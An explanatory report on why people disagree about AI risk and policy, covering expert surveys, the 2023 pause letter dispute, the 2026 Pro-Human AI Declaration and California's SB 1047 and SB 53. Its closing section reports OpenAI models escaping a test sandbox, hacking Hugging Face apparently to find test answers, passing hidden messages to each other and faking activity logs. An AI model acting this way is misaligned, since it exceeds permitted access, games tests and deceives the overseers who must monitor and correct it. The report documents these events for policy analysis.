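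Two doctoral students checked part of the models' work. They accepted 196 of 200 arguments without reservation and found nothing invented. But they compared the arguments with summaries the models had written, and they did not check how the models sorted the disagreements into types, the step that produced the percentages.

Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme does not separate disputes about what is true from disputes about what counts as evidence. Marc Andreessen's case against existential risk is largely about what counts as evidence. He told Fridman that the arguments for existential risk are untestable and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. More data on AI would not answer that objection unless the two sides first agreed on a test.

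### Tools and agents

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, after emailing 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale and said when people should build AGI. Field defined AGI more narrowly than usual, as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

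Respondents' beliefs tended to cluster into two sets. The "controllable tool" beliefs are that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. The "uncontrollable agent" beliefs are that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Respondents who wanted AGI soon leaned toward the first set. Their average agreement that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI was 3.4 out of 5, compared with 1.8 among those who wanted AGI never to be built.

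Field's two worldviews are groups of statements, and many respondents did not fit neatly into either. For example, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. Some of the links between statements are also weak. Field counted correlations as low as 0.25, which means that one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in another.

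Field then gave each respondent one of four short readings and asked the same questions again. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a WIRED article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Answers shifted slightly toward concern, but no reading had a statistically significant effect.

Field takes this as a sign that the worldviews are robust, but the test was too small and too brief to show that. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, and the reading took less than five minutes. A moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

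Field also suggests that some skeptics don't know the arguments. Only 21% of respondents knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to protect itself and gather resources. Those who knew more about it were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23), but this may be because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. In the eight-week exchange, the skeptics' estimates barely changed after a median of 80 hours of work, so ignorance of the arguments probably doesn't explain much of the divide.

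The response rate was 10%, so the percentages are unreliable as a picture of AI researchers in general. People interested in safety may have been more likely to answer, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship program that funded the study. The link between beliefs and preferred timing is less sensitive to who answered, though it could be exaggerated if people with strong opinions on either side were the most likely to reply.

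### Similar forecasts and different policies

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked participants for both forecasts and policy preferences. Participants were paid and spent an average of eight hours on the survey.

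Participants estimated the chance that each of three scenarios would best match AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do nearly all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. Participants then forecast the economy, both overall and within each scenario, and judged six policies.

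One proposal was a job guarantee, under which the federal government would offer work at $15 an hour or more, with benefits, to any adult who wanted it. A 0.5% tax on goods and services would pay for it. Another was a universal basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult citizen, paid for by a 15% tax on goods and services.

The table gives average probabilities, median forecasts for 2030 and the share of each group that supported each policy. Labor force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

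| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of moderate or rapid progress | 61% | 62% | 55% | 59% |
| Annual economic growth | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Effect of a job guarantee on participation, in points | +1.0 | +1.1 | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| Support for a job guarantee | 13.7% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 57.1% |
| Effect of a basic income on participation, in points | −2.0 | −1.6 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
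| Support for a basic income | 37.4% | 34.6% | 39.5% | 47.9% |

The public was four times as likely as economists to support a job guarantee, and forecasts of AI progress or economic growth can't explain the gap. Part of the explanation could be that the groups expect different effects from the policy. The public expected it to draw twice as many people into the labor force as economists did, though both groups expected the same 2-point gain in labor force participation if AI progress is rapid. The public also expected the policy to raise growth by 0.1 points, while economists expected no effect.

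These differences look too small to account for the gap. The economists' support for policies also did not follow their forecasts. They expected the job guarantee to raise participation more than any other policy on the list, but supported it least. Nearly three times as many of them supported a basic income, which they expected to lower participation.

In written comments, some economists called the guaranteed jobs expensive make-work. Others doubted that the government could choose useful projects, or thought that the program would draw workers away from more productive jobs. These are mostly causal claims, and the effects on growth and participation only partly capture them. The gap could therefore be a disagreement over what the program would achieve, like Ana's with Dan, or over how much the results matter, like Ben's with Carla. To tell which, Karger and colleagues would have needed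 forecasts of other effects, such as how many of the jobs would be worth doing, and some measure of how much people value secure work.

The groups were closer on retraining for displaced workers, which 71.8% of economists and 78.5% of the public supported. However, economists were more likely than the public to back a federal "Manhattan Project" to speed up AI (55.8% compared with 44.6%), and 21.1% of superforecasters backed it.

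### Where economists differ from one another

Karger and colleagues also broke down the variance, a measure of spread, in the economists' forecasts and concluded that the economists disagree about the economy rather than about AI. The economist Tom Cunningham had concluded the opposite in 2025: "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

They asked each economist for a low, a middle and a high forecast, fitted a curve to the three numbers and pooled the curves. They then divided the variance of the pool into four parts. For economic growth in 2030, the parts were:

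- 78.7% from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario
- 16.1% from economists who expected different growth in the same scenario
- 4.9% from each economist's uncertainty about which scenario would happen
- 0.3% from economists who gave the scenarios different odds

The two parts that come from individual uncertainty don't involve disagreement. The other two add up to 16.4%, and 98% of that comes from different expectations about what AI would do to growth.

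A rough calculation from the survey's figures shows why. A quarter of economists gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. The median growth forecast was 3.3% in the rapid scenario and 2.0% in the slow one, so moving 13.3 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid raises expected growth by only 0.133 × 1.3, or about 0.17 points. Within the rapid scenario, the middle half of economists forecast growth of 2.9% to 4.5%, a spread of 1.6 points.

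Economists who expected little extra growth gave reasons similar to those of Narayanan and Kapoor. They most often wrote that new technologies take decades to spread, and some mentioned shortages of energy and chips or an aging population. Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year around 2050, about the same as in the 1990s. The AI experts expected 5.3%.

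The breakdown is imperfect. Participants gave low and high forecasts only for the rapid scenario and for their overall view, so Karger and colleagues had to treat slow and moderate progress as one scenario. Economists disagreed most about the chance of slow progress, with the middle half of their answers running from 17% to 60%. The method probably counts this as disagreement about economic effects. By the same rough arithmetic, it accounts for about 0.26 points of growth, too little to reverse the result.

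The rapid scenario also has no upper limit. One economist may have imagined AI slightly better than people while another imagined the superintelligence of *AI 2027*, and the method would count their different growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small, because participants' written comments suggest they read the scenarios in similar ways. But the researchers accept that their sample may not include the people with the most extreme expectations, so Cunningham's claim could be right about the wider argument between economists and the heads of AI companies.

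Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 economists and AI experts, and 147 finished the survey, a response rate of about 3%, which was lower than Field's. The Forecasting Research Institute's shorter summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, refers to "69 leading economists", but only two of them came from the group that the working paper calls well-known. The sample was also younger and more European than the economists invited. Weighting the answers to correct for experience and location made little difference.

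### Do people choose forecasts to fit their values?

All three studies take people's stated beliefs at face value. If people instead pick the forecasts that suit their politics, as Sarewitz suggests, a dispute over values would look like a dispute over forecasts. Field's results are consistent with this, since the people who wanted AGI soon were the ones who believed they could always switch it off.

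The best-known evidence for this is a survey of about 1,500 American adults, reported in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012). The people who knew the most science and were best with numbers were the most divided over climate change, but they should have been the least divided if the disagreement came from not understanding the science. Those with more scientific knowledge saw less risk among people who favored hierarchy and individual freedom, and slightly more risk among people who favored equality and community.

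Kahan and colleagues argued that it is reasonable for an individual to adopt their group's view on climate change. One person's opinion has no noticeable effect on the climate, but it can lose them the respect of friends and colleagues. People with better reasoning skills are better at defending what their group believes. Disputes over AI may work the same way.

Koçak and colleagues cite this study but say they are asking where two arguments diverge, whereas explanations such as Kahan's concern why people hold their beliefs. This describes their method fairly, but they also expect disputes over forecasts to narrow as evidence accumulates. That will only happen if people hold their forecasts for reasons that evidence can change.

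The survey suggests that economists did not bend their forecasts to suit their politics. They opposed a job guarantee even though they predicted that it would bring people into work. The public and the economists also gave similar forecasts of AI progress and growth, although they favored different policies.

This evidence is limited because the figures are medians for whole groups, which may hide lower forecasts from economists who opposed the policy. The survey also showed everyone the same historical data, which may have made their forecasts more alike. And few people had a political identity tied to the labor force participation rate in 2030. Kahan's explanation applies best once a forecast has become a sign of group membership, as belief in climate change had in the United States by 2012. Forecasts of AI catastrophe may be closer to that point than forecasts of economic growth.

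An experiment could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning people different forecasts and then measuring their support for a policy. Baobao Zhang, a political scientist, did something close to this in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019). In three survey experiments, Zhang told American workers about automation's current and future effects on jobs. The information convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but it did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

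Those workers accepted an unwelcome forecast and kept the policy views they already had, whereas Kahan's account would predict that they would protect their politics by rejecting the forecast. This suggests that agreement about the future may not produce agreement about policy, at least when the forecast comes in a brief message and people have argued about the policies for decades. Rules for AI developers are newer, so opinions about them may be easier to change.

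Karger and colleagues could easily have tested this by asking whether participants would support each policy under rapid progress. They asked for forecasts of each policy's effects under rapid progress as well as overall, but asked about support only once, without naming a scenario. Some participants wrote that rapid progress would make a basic income inevitable. If many economists would support one in that scenario, their opposition today depends on how fast they expect AI to progress, and evidence of faster progress could change it.

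## From the 2023 pause letter to the 2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration

In the spring of 2023, the AI safety and AI ethics communities had opposing forecasts but supported several of the same rules. They still argued publicly over the pause letter. The organization behind the letter has since sought wider support, most recently with the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which both Steve Bannon and Ralph Nader signed.

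### The letter and the reply

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014, works to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale disasters. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter asked labs and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not quickly agree to pause. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, audits and liability for harm. It has more than 31,000 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

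The pause letter's first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. Three days after the letter came out, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) responded in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but thought that fearmongering and hype overshadowed them. They wanted regulation that would make companies disclose their training data, answer for what their products produce and stop exploiting workers.

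They also wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way. That is too strong, since the letter warned about propaganda and lost jobs and asked for liability rules. But it did not mention discrimination, the people traumatized by filtering AI outputs, or the artists whose work companies had used without permission.

### Forecasts, causes and values in the reply

The clearest disagreement over a forecast is about the letter's "powerful digital minds," which Gebru and colleagues called imaginary. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published the same day as their reply, the Future of Life Institute said it was assuming that AGI is possible and will come sooner than many had expected, but conceded that it might be wrong. The mathematical proofs of 2026 have since supported the institute's view, at least on capabilities.

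Margaret Mitchell, one of the four who replied, also objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute suggested using the amount of computation that goes into training.

In their reply, Gebru and colleagues also argued that talk of future catastrophe distracts people from present harm, and that describing AI as a mind leads people to trust its output and to blame the machine instead of the company that built it. They argued that the race to build larger models results from decisions made for profit, so regulation can change its course. The institute must have believed something similar, or it would not have asked for a pause.

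The remaining objections concern whose harm counts and who decides. The letter said that unelected tech leaders must not make decisions about AI. Gebru and colleagues agreed, but they did not want academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money to make them either. They wanted a say for the people AI affects most, such as gig workers and immigrants under surveillance at borders. They also rejected longtermism, the view that today's choices should give the most weight to their effects on the far future.

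Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, compared the complaints of the two camps and concluded that the chance of uncontrollable AI is arguably one root of the conflict, because it drives disputes about urgency, funding and even good faith. They also found a difference in values, with safety research mostly aiming to protect the greatest number of people, including future ones, and ethics research giving priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens.

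Institute staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits, and the other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. Even someone who came to fear superintelligence could therefore still object to that way of deciding what the public should worry about.

### Does fear of extinction crowd out present harms?

Researchers have tested the distraction claim more directly than any other objection. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Depending on their group, participants read five headlines with short introductions that described AI as a threat to humanity's existence, a source of present harms such as bias, or a benefit. A control group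 read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not tone.

Participants in the first experiment then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. Those in the second rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be, and those in the third rated all three.

Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which people still rated as more likely than extinction.

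The second experiment did find some sign of distraction. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, the same comparison showed a rise of 0.11 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Averaging the two with equal weight gives a fall of about 0.16 points. The experiments make a large effect on individuals unlikely, but a slight one is still possible.

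They also leave out the competition for limited resources that makes distraction plausible. Participants in the experiment could read about extinction without giving up reading about bias, but newspapers have limited space, legislators have limited time and foundations have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question.

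### What assuming AGI does to policy

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit based in Berlin, argues that taking the arrival of AGI for granted does its damage in institutions. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) argues that policymakers who do so treat a guess as a fixed constraint on all their other choices. They ask how to align superintelligence instead of asking what kinds of AI people want and who should build them. The paper treats AGI as one possible outcome of policy, which governments can promote or avoid.

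Energy is their main example. Someone who expects advanced AI to deliver fusion power has less reason to worry about how much electricity data centers use now. If fusion comes late, or doesn't help the towns whose water the data centers use, that person will have ignored a problem that governments could have dealt with earlier.

Loi and colleagues also object to the arithmetic behind longtermism. If extinction would destroy the value of countless future lives, even a 1% chance of it outweighs any harm to people alive today. Carla, in the earlier example, supported the safety rule at any risk above 0.5%. If she counted the accident as a loss of a billion units instead of 2,000, she would support the rule at any risk above one in 100 million, and no realistic evidence about AI could change her mind. She would also accept almost any violation of rights that slightly reduced the risk. The probabilities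 in such calculations are personal judgments, not measured frequencies, so Loi and colleagues think the calculations are falsely precise.

Loi and colleagues suspect that longtermists also neglect slower routes to disaster, such as human rights abuses that could weaken democracies until countries can no longer cooperate against any serious threat. They acknowledge that it would take empirical research to show how common this bias is.

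The argument about arithmetic works best against someone who thinks the risk is tiny and the future enormous. Many safety advocates don't reason this way. The concerned participants in the eight-week exchange put the risk at about 20%, and at those odds the interests of people alive today alone justify a great deal of effort. The charge that there is no evidence for expecting AGI has also weakened since September 2025, with the speedup METR measured at Anthropic.

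Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to safety research, and that its fellowship program placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that the safety community had influence. Showing that it diverted money and attention would require knowing where they would otherwise have gone, and a funder worried about extinction might have spent more on preventing pandemics instead.

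### Two groups of co-authors

Researchers in the two communities rarely publish together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to select the 6,442 about safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people with at least two of these papers.

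They found that 83.1% of the links joined two people in the same community. By a rough calculation from their percentages, about half would if people chose co-authors at random.

The real division may be less sharp, because 51% of these authors had used the vocabulary of both fields. The calculation apparently either leaves them out or assigns each of them to a side, since the study's percentages fit together exactly without a separate category for them. Safety researchers' links went to other safety researchers 73.5% of the time, or 2.77 such links for every link between the communities. The figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%, or 2.14 links. The share of links inside one community is then (2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%.

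Roytburg and Miller's best-known finding needs more caution. They write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but in their detailed results the figure is for authors. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of collaboration between the two communities. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so nearly all of the concentration comes from a common feature of academic networks, where a few prolific people connect everyone else. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics authors were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

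Specialists in most subjects write mainly with others in their field, and the study does not compare safety and ethics with other neighboring fields, so it can't show whether these researchers avoid one another or just work on different problems. The two fields produced almost the same number of papers, which is a little evidence about whether safety distracts from ethics. Ethics research might have grown faster without competition from safety, but safety has not pushed it out of the main conferences.

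### Agreement without shared reasons

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) had already proposed a way for these communities to cooperate without settling their differences. It took the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement from constitutional law, where the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed it in the 1990s. For example, two judges might agree to protect a protester's speech for different reasons, one because democracy needs open debate and the other because everyone has a right to speak their mind. Sunstein also described the reverse, in which people agree on an abstraction such as freedom of speech but disagree about what it covers.

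Stix and Maas think the first kind of agreement suits AI policy when a disagreement will not end soon and the need to act is urgent. For example, people worried about fraud and people worried about superintelligence could both want researchers to think harder before publishing methods that others could misuse. Both could also support rules against AI disinformation, limits on opaque systems that shape what people see and believe, and regulation of military AI. Policymakers would hear one proposal instead of two. Rules that don't assume any particular progress in AI should also stay useful for longer.

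Stix and Maas warn that division does harm. In 2003 a public quarrel between the nanotechnology researchers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left people thinking the field was split into irreconcilable sides, and they see this as a missed chance to get politicians to take the technology's risks seriously.

Their proposal has costs too:

- The agreement may collapse when AI changes, because nobody has worked out which future cases it covers.
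- It may end a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy.
- It may produce only vague principles. Stix and Maas regard this as the worst result, since the parties then stop discussing their differences and get no policy in return.

By their standard, the 2023 letter looks like a missed opportunity. Gebru and colleagues agreed with it about watermarks and unelected tech leaders, and they did not argue in their reply that a pause would do harm. They mostly objected to the reasons the letter gave in its first paragraph. A shorter letter that asked for audits, liability and labels on synthetic media might have won their support.

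But the method has a limit that Stix and Maas do not discuss. For someone who believes the distraction claim, signing a text about superintelligence has a downside even if the policy is harmless, because the signature draws more attention to the wrong problem. They could agree on a rule with the safety community only if the text does not mention the future they dispute.

### The superintelligence statement and the declaration

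The institute began to combine the two agendas in October 2023, when it published a letter with the youth group Encode Justice calling for three US policies against both present harms and emerging threats. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 instead made a single demand, a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The second condition responds to part of the 2023 criticism by giving the public a say as well as experts. The statement has more than 134,000 signatures, over four times as many as the pause letter.

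The statement gives no reasons, so it is an incompletely theorized agreement in form. Its early signatories included Bannon, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the actor Stephen Fry, who presumably had different motives. The statement could not easily unite the safety and ethics communities, though, because the proposed ban only matters to people who think superintelligence is possible.

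The next text, the Pro-Human AI Declaration, covered far more ground. A coalition of religious groups, labor unions, conservatives, progressives and AI researchers drafted it in a series of workshops and met in New Orleans in January 2026 to ratify it. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) announced the declaration on March 4. Its 33 principles include a ban on AI monopolies, criminal penalties for some executives, and the 2025 demand about superintelligence.

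The table compares what Gebru and colleagues asked for in 2023 with the closest principle in the declaration.

| The 2023 reply | The 2026 declaration |
|---|---|
| Make clear when people are seeing synthetic media | Label AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work |
| Hold builders accountable for what their products produce | Make developers and deployers liable for defects and inadequate safety controls |
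| Stop a few companies from centralizing power | Avoid AI monopolies and companies' undue influence over the rules |
| Disclose training data and model architectures | Describe capabilities honestly, and let people delete their personal data from training sets |
| Give the people most affected a say | Require democratic support for major changes to work and society |
| Prevent exploitative labor practices | Share prosperity broadly, with nothing on the working conditions of people who train or filter AI |
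| Reduce social inequities | No principle mentions discrimination or bias |
| Stop focusing on imagined digital minds | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it |

The institute had adopted much of its critics' agenda on labels, liability and corporate power. But the principles leave out discrimination, which the institute had listed first among AI's harms in its 2023 answers, and environmental damage, which was on the same list. A coalition that stretches from Bannon to the Progressive Democrats of America would probably have struggled to agree on either. This political breadth may have made the declaration somewhat less appealing to the AI ethics community.

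Some of the principles are also as vague as Stix and Maas feared. One says AI must be "transparent, accountable, reliable", which no company would dispute. Others are specific enough to turn into law, such as the one on testing chatbots before release for effects on suicidal users. A note above the principles in the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) says that signatories agree with the "spirit" of the principles, so each signatory is free to reject the details.

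### Who signed and what followed

By May 2026, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) listed more than 100 endorsing organizations, from the American Federation of Teachers to a sports photography site. No leading AI developer was among them, though a few engineers at Google and Meta signed as individuals. One early endorser, the Project Liberty Institute, said the provisions on liability and competition needed more work before they could become policy.

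Several people known for work on AI's present harms signed, including Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and co-founder of the AI Now Institute. Another was Marc Rotenberg, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy. In the week of the pause letter, the center had asked the US Federal Trade Commission to block new GPT releases. The roboticist Raja Chatila, an emeritus professor at the Sorbonne who works on the ethics of autonomous systems, also signed.

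The list does not include DAIR, the AI Now Institute, AlgorithmWatch or any of the four people who wrote the 2023 reply. They may have refused to sign, or the organizers may not have asked them. If they did refuse, likely reasons are the principle on superintelligence and the lack of any mention of discrimination. Gebru and colleagues had also already called the Future of Life Institute a longtermist organization with a dangerous ideology.

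None of the three texts has had its main demand met. No leading lab announced a pause in 2023, and no government has since prohibited superintelligence. The institute said that UNESCO had used the letter to press its members to adopt its AI ethics principles faster. On March 9, 2026, five days after the declaration came out, the institute announced that Governor Ron DeSantis had directed Florida's agencies to work with it on training for crisis counselors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. The directive fits the declaration's concern for children and families, but the timing alone does not show that the declaration caused it.

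Similar laws would not be strong evidence of influence either, because some of the ideas are older. California already had a law requiring bots to identify themselves when Stix and Maas wrote in 2021. Public support is easier to show. Hardin reports that 83% of Americans polled agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, though respondents were not asked what they would give up for it.

The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons has a narrower goal and more support from governments. Stix and Maas had already seen people with near-term and long-term worries working together on it. In September 2026, the institute, the Red Cross and six governments helped sponsor a forum in New York where ministers called on states to begin negotiating binding rules that November.

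## California's two frontier AI bills

On September 29, 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risk, and exactly a year later he signed another, SB 53. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent mass harm, while SB 53 requires them to publish their safety plans and report certain accidents. Most large AI companies opposed SB 1047, but far fewer opposed SB 53.

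### Thresholds, duties and penalties

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) start from the same measure of a model's size, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | More than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | More than 10^26 operations, at any cost |
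| **Companies covered** | All developers of such models, plus operators of large computing clusters | All developers of such models, but the main duties and the fines apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| **Harm to prevent** | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure or crimes by a barely supervised AI | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
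| **Central duty** | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of such harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| **Shutdown** | Be able to shut down every copy the developer controls | None |
| **Outside audits** | Every year from 2026 | None required |
| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| **Maximum fine** | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

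SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion to train, and up to $300 million for a later one. The attorney general could also have sued for damages. The fines would have applied only when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, whereas SB 53 allows fines for failing to publish a document.

### The futures behind the fight over SB 1047

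Supporters expected dangerous models soon. After the veto, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, warned in a press release from Senator Scott Wiener that catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly". If that forecast is right, a state that waits for proof of the danger before regulating may not act until after an attack.

Opponents expected several different futures. Open-source developers feared that they would be held responsible for what other people did with their models, and that only a few rich companies could take the risk. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune that people would hesitate to build on a model that its maker might have to switch off. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz, the firm Marc Andreessen co-founded, expected the bill to hurt startups. OpenAI wrote to Wiener that engineers would leave the state.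 Some critics said that any delay would help China.

The final text addressed part of the open-source objection. The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, so nobody would have had to recall downloaded weights. Meta's largest open model at the time, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well under the threshold. But the next generation would probably have crossed it, and its developers would have had to test what other people could modify the model to do. Whether a company should pay for harm that someone else does with its model is partly a question of values, so forecasts about AI cannot settle it alone.

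In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered models based on their size, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and said smaller models might be just as dangerous. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence of where AI capabilities were heading.

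A better forecast of training costs could have helped with that objection. Within four months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivaled leading American ones in reasoning. DeepSeek built it on an earlier model whose final training run cost about $5.6 million by the company's own figures, far below SB 1047's $100 million threshold. Newsom was right that the threshold would miss capable models, but a forecast of cheaper training would have supported changing the threshold more than having no law.

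Eight members of Congress from California made the plainest forecast when they urged a veto and called the bill's concerns "hypothetical". In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, then asked the eight whether they regretted the letter. Most declined to comment or did not reply. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna stood by their opposition, and Khanna said the federal government should do the regulating. Khanna's position, at least, does not seem to have depended on the forecast, since it did not change when the forecast failed.

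The investors' prediction is harder to check because it concerned the effects of liability, which California never imposed. The growth of the state's AI industry under SB 53 does not show what would have happened under SB 1047.

### From liability to disclosure

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group to study the most advanced models. Li, a prominent critic of the first bill, was one of the group's three leaders and so helped lay the groundwork for the second. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published in June, proposed a "trust but verify" approach in which companies would manage the risks themselves and disclose how, and outsiders would check them. In a press release, Senator Scott Wiener also cited the companies' reports of worrying jumps in what their models could do.

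Wiener had already introduced SB 53 as a narrower bill on whistleblowers and public computing. In July 2025 he expanded it with disclosure rules drawn from the report. Large developers must now publish a framework describing how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, and a summary of their assessments with each new model. Every few months they must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They may not make materially false statements about any of this.

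Some companies viewed SB 53 more favorably than SB 1047. In 2024 Anthropic asked for amendments to SB 1047 and then said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53. Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, told TechCrunch that SB 53 was a step toward the balance it wanted (*Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had criticized SB 1047, called SB 53 a "victory for reasonable voices". OpenAI did not endorse SB 53 and asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead. Andreessen Horowitz still objected to a state regulating how companies develop AI.

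These shifts are weak evidence that anyone's expectations had changed. SB 53 mostly made compulsory what the leading companies had already promised to do, so it added little burden. As in the earlier example, Ben can accept an undemanding rule without raising his estimate of the risk. The *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams disagree about nearly everything after 2029, but they endorsed similar disclosure rules that November.

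*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry pressure also weakened SB 53, which lost safety and liability provisions in order to pass. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection. SB 1047 would have protected all of a developer's employees, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. SB 53's new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Other employees who notice a danger have to rely on older labor law, which mainly protects people who report illegal conduct.

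### The first year of SB 53

The hack in the summer of 2026 was the law's first serious test. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into computer systems, and had turned off the filters that normally stop them from doing so. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in the only service connecting their test environment to the outside and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing open models, apparently because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own test.

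OpenAI did not have to report any of this to California. A state official told legislators on August 10 that the hack fell below the law's threshold. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, usually death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception that happens in a test designed to provoke it.

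The fourth definition may cover more than the state acknowledged. OpenAI's test was designed to provoke hacking, not deception. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Someone could argue that this behavior meets the definition, though the law does not explain how to show a "materially increased" risk.

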